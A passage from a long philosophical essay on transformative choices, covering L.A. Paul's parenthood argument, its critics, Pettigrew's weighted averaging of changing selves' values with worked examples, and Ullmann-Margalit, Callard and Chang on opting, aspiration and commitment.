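If Paul is right, a childless person's preference about parenthood is weak evidence of what would be good for them, at least where it rests on what they imagine parenthood to be like. Others must still respect that preference, just as they must respect the arthritic man's preference for his herbal tonic.

Villiger points out that the argument assumes that values are real mental states that people consult when they deliberate. Economists who define preferences by choices, as Samuelson proposed, would not recognise the problem. For them, a couple's decision to have a child is rational as long as it is consistent with the couple's other choices.

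### Similar experiences and imagination

Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn something about parenthood in advance, for instance by bringing up a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Meena Krishnamurthy adds the examples of babysitting and raising a cat. Sharadin (2015) argues that people can form reasonable expectations about what an outcome will be like, and that these are enough for a rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lost sleep and lack of money, which new parents usually face and many graduate students already know.

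Paul answers that looking after other people's children is a different kind of experience because it doesn't involve pregnancy, birth or the hormonal changes that affect new mothers and fathers. When Harman described her own experience, Paul conceded that Harman might have known what parenthood would be like. If so, Paul says, having a child was not epistemically transformative for Harman, because she had already had the relevant experience.

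This answer protects the definition but limits the argument. If parenthood isn't transformative for people who have had enough to do with children, the argument applies only to those who haven't, and it is hard to say how many they are. The argument also depends on what counts as a new kind of experience. Paul requires the kind to be new, not just the instance, because otherwise eating any new apple would be epistemically transformative. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, describes Andrew, an emergency doctor who becomes a patient after an accident. His hospital stay is a new experience if the kind is "being a hospital patient", but not if the kind is "being cared for". Nothing about it surprises him, yet it changes how he sees his patients and colleagues. Randell thinks such experiences can still be transformative.

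Amy Kind argues that people can learn much about what an unfamiliar experience would be like by imagining it. They can picture a first evening of babysitting, and someone skilled at imagining could work up from there in stages to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly also blames poor imagination for people's ignorance of unfamiliar experiences, but she thinks overconfidence contributes too. The family of a depressed person may be so sure they can imagine his condition that they don't believe what he tells them about it.

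Paul's side can reply that people do form pictures of parenthood but cannot tell whether those pictures are accurate. Yuri Cath has a good answer, which Randell sets out. A parent who imagines having a second child relies on memories of the first, which are incomplete and partly reconstructed. If that imperfect picture is good enough for knowledge, as Paul must accept, an imperfect picture based on similar experiences may be good enough too. Villiger also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. People could be good or bad at predicting both, but either way the finding undermines the idea that transformative choices are a special case.

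These replies are weakest for the blind woman. She has no experience of anything like sight from which to scale up.

### Value without acquaintance

Dougherty and colleagues argue that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine Mary reading a flyer for a free funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent reason to think she would value it, and it would be rational for her to go in.

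People who have never spent a year in solitary confinement don't know what it is like, but they know enough to turn down a small reward for enduring it. What an experience is like also differs from its value. Mary and her guard may both know how sugar and salt taste, yet Mary may prefer sugar and the guard salt.

Knowing how bad the alternative is can sometimes be enough to make a choice rational. Rachel McKinnon points out that before they transition, many trans people suffer from severe depression and are at risk of suicide. A person in that situation may not know what life after transition will be like, but staying as she is may be so bad that transition is still a rational choice.

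Paul replies that people ordinarily want to choose parenthood based on what the experience is like, and that people who enter the closet because of the reviews are not choosing on that basis. The reply is correct, but it concedes a good deal by allowing that a choice can be rational without acquaintance with the experience, as long as the person decides on a different basis.

Dougherty and colleagues also argue that Paul's reasoning would rule out almost every decision. Suppose Mary, now out of her room, is asked on a date. Accepting might eventually lead to a child, so decision theory requires her to assign a value to parenthood before she can say yes. Paul cannot easily dismiss this objection by pointing out that the chance is small, because she holds that the value of being a parent may be extreme enough to outweigh everything else.

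### Trying durian

Reviews are rarely unanimous. Suppose that 60 per cent of people like you value eating durian at +5 and 40 per cent value it at −4, and that declining is worth 0. The expected value of trying it is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−4) = 3 − 1.6 = 1.4.

Richard Pettigrew defends treating your own values as something you can be uncertain about, like tomorrow's weather. You don't know whether you will like durian, so you assign that a probability, p. If liking it is worth 5, disliking it −4, and not trying it 0, the expected value of trying it is 5p − 4(1 − p) = 9p − 4. You should therefore try it whenever p is greater than 4/9, and you can work this out without knowing what durian tastes like. Pettigrew also has a method for weighing the preferences of earlier and later selves, but it isn't needed here because eating durian leaves your other preferences the same.

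You can't tell from "I loved it" whether to assign an experience a value of +5 or +50, which is Paul's point about intensity. Tasters could help more by comparing durian with foods you already know, such as by saying that it is as good as a ripe mango or as bad as sour milk. This works for fruit, but a familiar comparison for one's love for a child is harder to find.

Paul's deeper objection is that the calculation uses other people's values. On her account, authenticity requires that the person choosing give the experience its value herself, and the +5 and −4 are what other people thought of durian. One can reply that the numbers are evidence about the eater's own values, since she would have no reason to use them if she were certain that her tastes were unlike everyone else's. Several writers whom Villiger surveys defend testimony in this way. A patient who asks others how they coped with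 an operation is still making her own choice. She lacks an understanding of why she would value the result, and Paul is right that people want this when they decide whether to have children, but lacking it does not make the choice irrational.

The phrase "people like you" raises a further difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss holds that a person can know a probability only if she can rule out belonging to a group with a different probability. Suppose 50 per cent of women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. On Moss's view, a woman who plans to decline an epidural, or is undecided, does not know that she has a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous experience.

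The same can happen with durian. Suppose that only 20 per cent of people who hate blue cheese like durian. For people who hate blue cheese, the expected value of trying durian is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2.2, so they should decline. If they used the general figure of 60 per cent, they would wrongly decide to try it.

Moss's point is about knowledge, but expected value requires only reasonable probabilities. Someone who has no idea that cheese matters, or who can't tell which group she belongs to, may do best to use 60 per cent. The worry is more serious for parenthood, because nobody knows which traits matter. Paul cites research in which parents with children at home reported lower life satisfaction on average, and other work in which fathers reported higher satisfaction than childless men but mothers did not report higher satisfaction than childless women. She suspects that more data will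 be of limited help, because only the experience provides the self-knowledge needed to work out which group one would end up in. The evidence also falls short because it compares parents with other people who have no children, whereas a woman who is deciding needs to know how her own life would go with and without a child.

### What the experiments can show

The psychologists Samuel Zimmerman and Tomer Ullman (2020) studied how people might reason about new experiences. They began with a computer model of someone who has eaten green grapes and green broccoli and now finds a yellow, grape-shaped object. The model groups foods into categories and assumes that foods in the same category tend to share a shape and a taste but may differ in colour. It therefore predicts that the new object will taste like a green grape and be about as good to eat. The simulation shows how a choice about something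 new can rest on evidence, though it does not show that people reason this way. Zimmerman and Ullman say that the model would have little evidence to use if the choice were to swap one sense for another.

People recruited online imagined two doors, one leading to five minutes with a puppy and the other to five minutes of mild electric shocks. Everyone preferred the puppy. In one study, 71 per cent said they would first press a button that would make the puppy even more enjoyable. In another, the button would make the shocks more enjoyable than the puppy, and only 31 of 64 people said they would press it. In a later study, participants could choose to become more intelligent but less happy, or less intelligent but happier. About half chose to stay as they were.

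The participants knew in advance how much more they would enjoy the puppy or the shock, and many still refused. So people also hesitate over a transformation for reasons other than not knowing the experience's value. But the buttons were imaginary, and some people may have been wary of the method. One participant said that enhancing the puppy would be like taking a drug. What most people would choose also does not settle what it is rational to choose.

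Paul also makes a claim about what people ordinarily do and think they should do, which experiments can test directly. *Deciding to be authentic* (Oktar and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five preregistered experiments on why people sometimes favour intuition over deliberation. In the first, 654 participants thought that some kinds of decision called for intuition and others for deliberation. An earlier conference paper on the same research, *You Should Really Think This Through*, reports that these opinions differed from participants' accounts of how they actually decide, and helped to predict the choices participants reported. In the second experiment, 555 participants judged someone's confidence and authenticity differently depending on whether that person had chosen intuitively or deliberately, and these judgements varied across kinds of decision in much the same way as the opinions in the first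 experiment. Oktar and Lombrozo conclude that people favour intuition where authenticity matters to them, as it may in choosing a romantic partner.

Many people may consider the choice to have a child authentic because it came from a gut feeling, rather than from the careful comparison of imagined futures that Paul says the culture expects of couples. If so, this would weaken Paul's claim that an authentic choice requires imagining the outcomes, as an account of what people ordinarily mean by authenticity. The gut feeling would not make the choice any better informed, since a person with a strong gut feeling about having a first child knows no more about what it is like than someone who has thought about it for years.

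## Choosing when the choice will change one's preferences

If people could know in advance exactly how they would feel about every option after choosing it, Paul's worry about what they cannot know would disappear, but a different problem would remain. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. With her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction, while the conservation job would suit her well. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her as she is now.

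Aneri has all the facts she needs, but she doesn't know which of her values to decide by. Some illustrative numbers make the conflict easier to see. In this example, doing conservation work would also make her a little fonder of it.

| | Value of police work | Value of conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 4 | 6 |
| Aneri after joining the police | 9 | |
| Aneri after taking the conservation job | | 7 |

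The same conflict makes it hard to say whether a person has lived prudently. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) relates a prudent life to the person's own concept of the good, but points out that this concept can change radically over time.

### Deciding by present preferences

Decision theorists typically evaluate a choice by the preferences a person has when she decides. On this rule Aneri should take the conservation job, which she now values at 6, against 4 for the alternative. The rule is partly right, because it would be odd to say that she held her current values at all if she were happy to do anything that would replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy.

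However, the rule gives absurd results for simple tastes. Pettigrew imagines that he likes lemon sorbet best on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream best on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday which to deliver on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew's brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

One could reply that Pettigrew wants to enjoy his ice cream on both days, so nothing he really values has changed. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, distinguishes more generally between attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence and ideals, which are not. A man may want to be married only if he would still want it once he was married. Someone whose ideal is honesty wants to be honest in ten years' time even if they will have stopped caring about honesty by then. If Aneri likes self-direction in the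 way that people like sorbet, its absence from police work is no objection once she has stopped missing it, but if self-direction is one of her ideals, the objection remains.

Even a preference that expresses an ideal may not deserve final authority. In an example from Pettigrew, Fernando can sign a binding agreement for his pension scheme to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but he knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. If only present preferences count, he may bind his older self as he likes, even though he has decent reasons for both preferences and the earlier one is not wiser for coming first.

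A defender of the rule can say that future preferences already count through present ones, because most people now want their later lives to go well. But the weight of future preferences then depends on how much a person cares about the future. A young man who felt nothing about his old age would have no reason to save for it. Shemmer reports in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons* that Derek Parfit saw this as a main weakness of theories that derive reasons from desires. Shemmer agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

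### Deciding by the preferences one will have

Aneri could instead rate each job by how much she will value it while doing it. Police work then wins by 9 to 7.

This seems fair to the person who has to live with the result, but Pettigrew objects that it puts too much emphasis on getting what one wants at the moment one wants it. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will very much want to have written one and will see little value in a half-finished manuscript. Once the book is published, she will no longer care. So she will never get what she wants while she wants it, yet it would be reasonable for her to write the book.

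He also objects that the rule makes it too easy to choose to change. It would require Aneri to change for a slightly better fit at the end, however much her values would alter. In the extreme, she would have to connect herself to Zinke's preference adjustment machine. A defender can exclude the machine by counting only autonomous preferences, as Bykvist does in his own discussion. But that restriction probably doesn't exclude police training, which changes people by ordinary means.

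### When later approval misleads

People often rely on later preferences when they choose something because they will be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks when this is a good reason. She once sensibly stayed in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked. But a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way. If she has one, she will love it and be glad she did. Harman thinks the girl should nevertheless wait until she is older.

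The later gladness need not be a mistake. The young mother may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. Harman concludes that the following principle is false:

- If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will not then be in a worse position to judge, she should prefer it now.

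The principle looks plausible because a similar one seems to hold for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will be 70 per cent confident that it will rain on Saturday, you should probably be 70 per cent confident today. Your present and later beliefs both aim at the truth, so you can treat your better-informed later self as an expert. Preferences have no such common aim. What you can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that changes. The mother loves a particular child whom the girl does not yet love, so the mother's reason is not available to the girl.

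A quicker objection to the girl's reasoning is that it supports both choices, because if she waits, she will have a different child later and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that the reasoning must therefore be flawed, but thinks the objection doesn't identify the flaw. It would be unreasonable for the girl to have a baby now, yet someone might conclude from the objection that either choice is reasonable.

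Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice does not help her choose. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would be only moderately glad that she had been prudent.

Harman's more controversial example concerns parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear. If they refuse it, they will come to love the man he becomes, and he will probably be glad that they refused. Harman thinks they should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's life in important ways. Barnes's arguments about disability give reason to question that premise, but Harman's criticism of the parents' reasoning doesn't depend on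 it. The parents' later gladness would come from attachment to their son as he is, and they would feel it whether or not deafness had made his life worse. It is therefore poor evidence that they chose well, much like the contentment of people who would be content whatever happened.

Later approval of an option is a good sign when the option's merits would produce it, as with the paper. Harman says it can fail as a sign when the later attitude is unreasonable, or when it comes from misleading evidence, from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. She applies this to a case close to Aneri's, in which a person who joins the army reserves will become tougher and more respectful of authority, and will come to value those traits. Harman thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that the person should join.

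The strength of this objection depends on the role of later approval. Harman treats it as evidence of which choice is better. On a preference-satisfaction theory, satisfying a preference is part of what makes a choice better, so it would not matter in the same way that the preference came from a new character. Someone who holds that theory can accept everything Harman says about evidence and still advise Aneri to join the police.

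### Preferences that hold on either path

Aneri might avoid the conflict by counting only preferences she would have whichever job she took. If she would want to live near her sister either way, that preference can count in favour of the closer job. But this rule gives no guidance on the main issue, because she will presumably come to prefer whichever job she takes. Bykvist gives a similar case, in which a philosopher can teach in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden and will prefer the life he chooses. In another of his cases, a person will regret either choice. If she marries, she will develop perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish she were single, and if she stays single, she will have lower standards and wish she had married.

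Bykvist argues that the rule is unsafe even when it does give an answer. He uses positive numbers for lives a person likes, negative numbers for lives she dislikes, and 0 for indifference. Suppose a woman can stay in her home town or move abroad.

| | Her attitude to life at home | Her attitude to life abroad |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays | 0 | −2 |
| If she moves | 8 | 6 |

If she stays, she rates life at home 0 and life abroad −2. If she moves, she rates them 8 and 6. She prefers life at home on either path, so by the rule it is better for her. But it is also plausible that a life is good for someone if and only if she would like it while living it. By that principle, life abroad is good for her and life at home is not, because she would like living abroad but be indifferent to living at home. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the rule and this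 principle contradict each other.

Bykvist gives up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her. He thinks only your feelings about a life while you are leading it matter, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. He had reached the same conclusion about choice in *Prudence for Changing Selves*. This view favours the woman moving abroad, which is sensible if life there would really please her, but less clearly so if moving would merely make her like every possible life more. For Aneri, it again favours the police, which brings back Pettigrew's complaint that her present values count for nothing.

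### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He treats a person as a group of her past, present and possible future selves, and asks how to combine their values, much as one might combine the forecasts of several climate scientists.

Pettigrew explains why beliefs do not require the same treatment. Suppose you make a decision for a group using your own beliefs, after taking account of what everyone else thinks. The others may say that you got the facts wrong, but they can't complain of unfairness, because all of you were trying to find out the truth. They can complain of unfairness if you use only your own values, and Pettigrew thinks your other selves have a similar complaint. They would have no such complaint if there were one correct scale of value that everybody was trying to discover, since a change in values would then be a change of opinion. But that would require a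 fact about whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by how much, which he finds implausible.

Pettigrew distinguishes a person's local utilities, the values she has at one time, from her global utilities, the values she should use to make decisions. One might object that her present values already reflect how much she cares about her other selves, so she has no need to combine her values with theirs. Pettigrew replies that utilities represent real states of mind, and that what a person values now differs from how much weight she should give to what she will value later.

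A vote among the selves would not be enough. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, no way of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets three modest conditions:

- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single member's ranking always decides the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

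Pettigrew therefore needs more than rankings. A University of Bristol summary of his project says that he takes global utility to be a weighted average of local utilities. For an option a,

V(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a),

where uᵢ(a) is the value that self i gives to the option, wᵢ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. When a person is unsure how she will change, the calculation also has to include the probability of each possible future self. Aneri knows how she will change, so we can leave probabilities out and consider only her present self and her later self on each path.

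With a weight of 0.3 on the present self and 0.7 on the later one:

- Police work: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 1.2 + 6.3 = 7.5
- Conservation work: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 1.8 + 4.9 = 6.7

So she should join the police. If the present self has a weight of 0.6 instead, police work scores 2.4 + 3.6 = 6.0 and conservation work scores 3.6 + 2.8 = 6.4, so she should take the conservation job. In general, if w is the weight of the present self, police work scores 9 − 5w and conservation work scores 7 − w. Both score 6.5 when w = 0.5.

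| Weight on present self | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 9 | 7 |

In the top row only present preferences count, and in the bottom row only later ones do. An average lets Aneri give some weight to both, but the answer then depends entirely on how much weight she gives each, and she needs some basis for choosing that number.

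### Setting the weights

In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew compares the weights to moral obligations. A person's decisions affect her future selves, so she must take their values into account, though she may be permitted to give her own "a bit more weight". She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. Blandine, for example, wanted for years to play in a band but has recently abandoned that wish for particle physics. On the day a university offers her a place, her friends ask her to join their new band. If only her present and future values count, she has no reason to hesitate. If her past values also have some weight, her years of wanting to be a musician could give her some reason to join the band.

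Pettigrew also considers making the weight of a self depend on how near it is in time or how similar it is to the present self. Weighting by similarity would favor Aneri's present values, because joining the police would change her more than conservation work would. Suppose her conservation self keeps a weight of 0.7 but her police self gets only 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for her present self on that path. Police work then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, and conservation work still scores 6.7. This is a reasonable way to prevent a slightly better fit from justifying any change, however large, but it also makes it harder for people to escape values they would be better off without. For example, a woman who has learned from poverty to expect very little might resemble a confident future self least, so that self would get the least weight.

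Similarity does not resolve Harman's worry. Mary would be much the same person after a fifth child, except that she would love the child intensely. Suppose she now values having another child at 2 and stopping at four at 6. If she has the child, she will value having done so at 10, and if she stops, she will still value stopping at 6. With a weight of 0.3 on her present self and 0.7 on her future self, having the child scores 0.6 + 7 = 7.6 and stopping scores 6. A defender of averaging must either accept that she should have the child or find a reason to discount preferences that come from love for someone who does not exist yet. The second option seems better, but the reason would have to come from outside the formula.

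Rachael Briggs has a different answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as inspired by prudence. Briggs privileges the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had in some other life, but does not privilege present preferences over future ones. If we read this as giving equal weight to Aneri's two selves on each path, the jobs tie at 6.5. If we weight each self by how long it lasts, a thirty-year career counts for far more than the few weeks she spends deciding, and joining the police comes out ahead. The distinction between actual and merely possible preferences is plausible when one looks back on a life, but it is harder to apply beforehand, because Aneri's choice will settle which later preferences are actual. The preferences that approve of joining the police will count only if she joins, since otherwise she will never have them.

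### Comparing one self's numbers with another's

All these calculations assume that a 9 from the police self means more than a 7 from the conservation self. But, as with the man on the bus before and after his change of heart, nothing fixes how one self's scale compares with the other's. We can halve every number on the police self's scale, so that her 9 becomes 4.5, and represent her preferences just as well. With a weight of 0.3 on the present self, police work now scores 1.2 + 3.15 = 4.35, while conservation work scores 6.7. No choice of weights would now favour police work.

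Ratings have a similar problem when people use the same scale differently after an injury than before it. A new police officer who says she loves her job may find it deeply satisfying, or she may have picked up a more emphatic way of talking.

According to the encyclopedia, Pettigrew's "matching intervals solution" tries to solve the problem by scaling the utility functions of different selves to each other. A shared interval could help with this. Suppose that Aneri would mind a day of migraine exactly as much after police training as she does now. If the gap between a day with a migraine and one without is 1 on her present scale and 2 on her police scale, the police numbers are twice as large as they should be, so they need to be halved. If the gap is 1 on both scales, the 9 needs no correction.

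The police self raises another problem because she appears in only one of the two sums. In an ordinary group, shifting all of one member's values by the same amount doesn't change which option wins, but here it can. If we subtract 3 from every number on the police self's scale, her preferences stay the same, but police work falls from 7.5 to 5.4 and loses. A shared interval sets the size of her units but not the position of her zero. Bykvist's distinction between liking, disliking and indifference suggests one solution, which is to set each self's zero at the point where she is indifferent.

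Paul doubts that such comparisons are meaningful. The encyclopedia connects her doubt with research on how disabled people judge their own welfare, which suggests that comparing welfare in this way is difficult. Police training might also change how much Aneri minds a migraine, and we would need another fixed point to find out. But we can't do without comparisons altogether. Briggs, for example, must know how a present 4 compares with a later 9 to treat them alike. People also make rough comparisons that seem right, as when a man says he cares less about football than he did at fifteen. These may be enough when one option is far ahead, but not when the scores are as close as 7.5 and 6.7.

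### Future selves as third parties

Paul's other objection, from 2022, is that Pettigrew treats a person's future self as a third party. The weighted average resembles the formulas economists use to combine different people's preferences. But if Aneri joins the police, she herself will put on the uniform and find that she likes it, so her police self is not a stranger whose interests she must balance fairly against her own.

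Pettigrew has a partial reply. In LSE's *Dementia, Decision-Making and Changing Selves*, he says his approach is partly inspired by Parfit's view of persons, and he describes himself as a person extended through time. His selves are parts of one life, so Aneri need not regard the police officer she might become as somebody else to average their values. She already does something similar when she gives up a holiday to pay into a pension.

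The objection is stronger against his reasons for averaging than against the formula itself. The members of a committee exist whatever the committee decides, and each can complain if the others ignore her. Aneri's police self will exist only if Aneri joins the police, so if she takes the conservation job, nobody with police values will be there to complain. Fairness therefore cannot be the whole reason for giving those values weight in advance. Aneri could still use the formula, but the weight she gives her police self would then reflect how willing she is to become that sort of person, rather than what she owes to someone who already exists.

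## Choosing in order to become someone different

Aneri doesn't yet hold the values that favour becoming a police officer. If her willingness to become one affects how she should choose, it matters whether she has any reason to be willing.

*Aspiration*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of a book by the philosopher Agnes Callard, describes how philosophers usually picture deliberation. A person starts with certain beliefs and desires and works out what follows from them. This explains why someone who wants to read Homer has a reason to learn Greek, but makes it hard to see how anyone could have a reason to acquire a value she lacks. If she already cared about the thing, she would not need to acquire the value, and if she doesn't care about it, her present desires seem to give her no reason to start.

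Suppose Nora, a nurse in her thirties, is thinking of entering a convent. She believes vaguely in God and finds prayer dull, but the sisters she has met at work seem to see something in it that she doesn't. If she joins them, she will probably come to care a great deal about prayer and obedience and much less about her career.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, compared decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. At the small end are choices between options a person has no preference between, such as identical sweets in a bowl, where she can only pick one. At the large end is what Ullmann-Margalit calls opting. A person opts when four things are true of her choice:

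- It is likely to change her core beliefs and desires, and to do so abruptly.
- She cannot go back, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She is aware of this, and believes that she has a genuine choice between the options.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may judge the success of her life partly by comparison with it.

One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. A person who converts also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels that she has no alternative and comes to see her old life as wrong. A person who drifts knows that she is making decisions but doesn't notice that they are big ones. Nora would be opting if she weighed the hospital against the convent and chose the convent. She would be drifting if she helped in the convent garden on Saturdays, moved into the guest room when her lease ended, and realised at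 forty that she was living as a nun.

Ullmann-Margalit thinks the usual idea of rational choice does not cover opting. Nora can choose whatever best satisfies her desires, given her beliefs, but entering the convent would replace those desires and beliefs, which Ullmann-Margalit calls her "rationality base".

Some changes of this kind, such as revising a few beliefs after reading a new drug trial, cause Nora no trouble because there are rules for working out how her other beliefs should change. Opting also alters how a person assigns values and what she notices as evidence. Ullmann-Margalit compares it to a gestalt switch, as when a drawing of a vase suddenly looks like two faces. Nora may come to think of a silent hour as the best part of her day, and she can't predict what else will look different to her.

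In a footnote to a later version of the essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He had not wanted a father's preferences, but he approved of them once he had them. She asks who is to say whether he chose correctly, and on whose behalf.

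Ruth Chang (2015) replies in *Transformative Choices* that expected future preferences can already count by influencing present ones. Those who think Aneri should decide by her present preferences say much the same. If Nora learns that most of the sisters are glad they entered, she may become keener to join them. The reply works better for Aneri, whose change is predictable, than for Nora, who can't say which preferences she should take into account.

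### Small steps

Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes optimal choices from merely reasonable ones, and she thinks a person who can't make an optimal choice may still be able to make a reasonable one. She suggests breaking the big step into smaller, reversible ones. A couple can live together before they marry. A professor who is offered a chair in a country she has never visited can teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family before deciding. By that time she may no longer regard it as a big decision. Chang thinks ordinary theories of rational choice could adopt the same strategy as a rule.

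Changing in small steps isn't always possible, since nobody can have a child on a trial basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether, when it is possible, each step could be rational even if making the whole change at once would not have been. It could, because a person's standards may change as she does.

Suppose Nora prays for one hour a week and thinks three would be ideal. She judges other amounts by how far they are from three, so five hours would be no better than one, and seven would be worse. Suppose also that whenever she reaches her ideal, habit raises it by two hours. She goes from one hour to three, then to five, then to seven, each time moving to the amount she thinks best at the time. Yet at the start she would have preferred staying at one hour to ending up at seven.

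Being able to reverse the steps doesn't help her, because she can go back to one hour at any time but no longer wants to. Drifting has the same structure. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that a series of small commitments can lock a person into a career or a marriage "without his ever having made a definite decision about it".

Nora can guard against this by comparing each new stage with where she started, as well as with the stage before. If the earlier Nora would object to praying for seven hours, the present Nora should be able to say what she has learned that the earlier one didn't know. The earlier Nora shouldn't have a veto, though, since her standards may be what needs to change.

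### Choosing to find out

Paul thinks a single large step can be rational if people choose it to discover what it is like and who they would become. Nora can't know what convent life would be worth to her, but she may know whether she wants to make that discovery. If she does, entering satisfies a preference she already has. If she would rather not know, she can rationally stay at the hospital. The choice is also authentic in Paul's sense, since she doesn't rely on other people's ratings.

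The proposal works best when the alternative is to stay the same. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) cites an argument by Capps that choosing among several transformative options, such as going to college, joining the military or taking a job abroad, poses a special problem because the costs of each are unknowable. If Nora could either enter the convent or adopt a child, both would show her who she would become, so a wish to discover this doesn't help her choose between them. Callard similarly objects that Paul gives no way to value one discovery more than another. Paul could reply that Nora may be more curious about one life than the other. But if she is more curious about the convent because it seems more worthwhile, she is still relying on a judgement about its value.

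The other main objection is that people who choose this way neglect those affected by the choice. A man who becomes a father to find out what fatherhood is like seems to have left out the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Paul could treat this as a moral objection, which would apply equally to a man who has a child because he expects to enjoy it. That reply is fair, but the objection isn't only moral. A father might learn most of what he wanted to know in the first few years, and nobody thinks his reasons for being a father would then run out. Chang similarly says that the choice is mainly about bringing a child into one's life and the world, so it is odd to treat it as a choice about whether to gain knowledge.

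### Learning to value something

Callard thinks people can act for a value before they fully grasp it. The abstract of her *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) gives the example of someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She knows it is a defect in her that she doesn't yet appreciate it, and she feels the need to improve. Callard calls this process aspiration and the reasons that guide it proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value of which the person has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes.

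Suppose the learner enrols in a music course because she wants to hear what there is to hear in a symphony that still bores her. Callard argues that familiar kinds of reasons can't explain what she is doing. If she wanted only the credit, she would be content to get it without listening to anything, and if she already loved the music, she could listen to it at home.

Aspiration is different from character planning. The man who learned to like dry white wine so that he could join his friends' tasting evenings knew from the start that he wanted their company. If they had met to drink beer, a liking for beer would have served him as well. The aspiring connoisseur thinks she is missing something in the wine. She can't fully specify her goal in advance, and she expects her idea of it to improve as she learns.

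Aspiration also differs from what the dean did to Beth. Aspirants "aim to direct their own ethical attention", Callard writes in a passage Halpern quotes in *What the Straus Center Is Reading*. A teacher may tell the music student what to listen for, but the student has sought the teacher out and does the listening herself. According to Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory*, Callard concludes that people are responsible for creating themselves.

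Friedman's obedient wife is a problem for this contrast. If she works to overcome her reluctance to wash the dishes, she directs her own attention as much as the music student does, but her upbringing gave her both the ideal and the sense that she falls short of it. Callard could answer that proleptic reasons must aim at something of real value, and that the wife's ideal has none. This may be right, but the question then becomes whether obedience is worth valuing, as it does under the substantive tests.

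It is less clear whether the reasons depend on success, partly because an aspiration can fail in two ways. The music student may work hard and never come to love music. Callard's account is supposed to make it rational to begin before anyone knows how things will turn out, so this failure shouldn't show that she had no reason to enrol. Or there may be nothing to appreciate. A man who spends ten years trying to grasp the wisdom of a fraudulent guru may have been reasonable to start, given what he had heard, but his reason rested on a mistake, like the arthritic man's reason for taking the tonic. He might also become convinced that he had found the wisdom, so a person's own sense of success can't settle whether the reason was good.

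Wolfson (2024) objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants are strangely joyless, respecting their pursuits intellectually but having no actual desire to engage in them. Real beginners in a music class often like something about the music already, and an ordinary wish to hear more may be enough to get them to the next class. This plausibly describes many beginners, but probably not someone who sits through a four-hour opera she dislikes because she suspects the fault is hers.

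### Committing oneself

In all these accounts, most of the change comes from what follows the choice, such as years of convent life or months of listening. Chang argues that choosing can itself change a person.

Chang's account applies when a person's other reasons don't settle the matter. Suppose having a child would be better for someone in some ways and worse in others, and neither life would be better overall. If the two lives were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as the offer of a part-time nanny, should settle the choice, but often it doesn't. Chang says that such options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. The person can then commit herself to something in one of them, such as the bond between parent and child. Chang holds that the commitment creates a new reason, which may make having a child what she has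 most reason to do. She has changed from someone for whom the two lives were on a par into someone for whom one is better. The change can be as small as becoming, to some extent, a person who prefers beach holidays to mountain ones.

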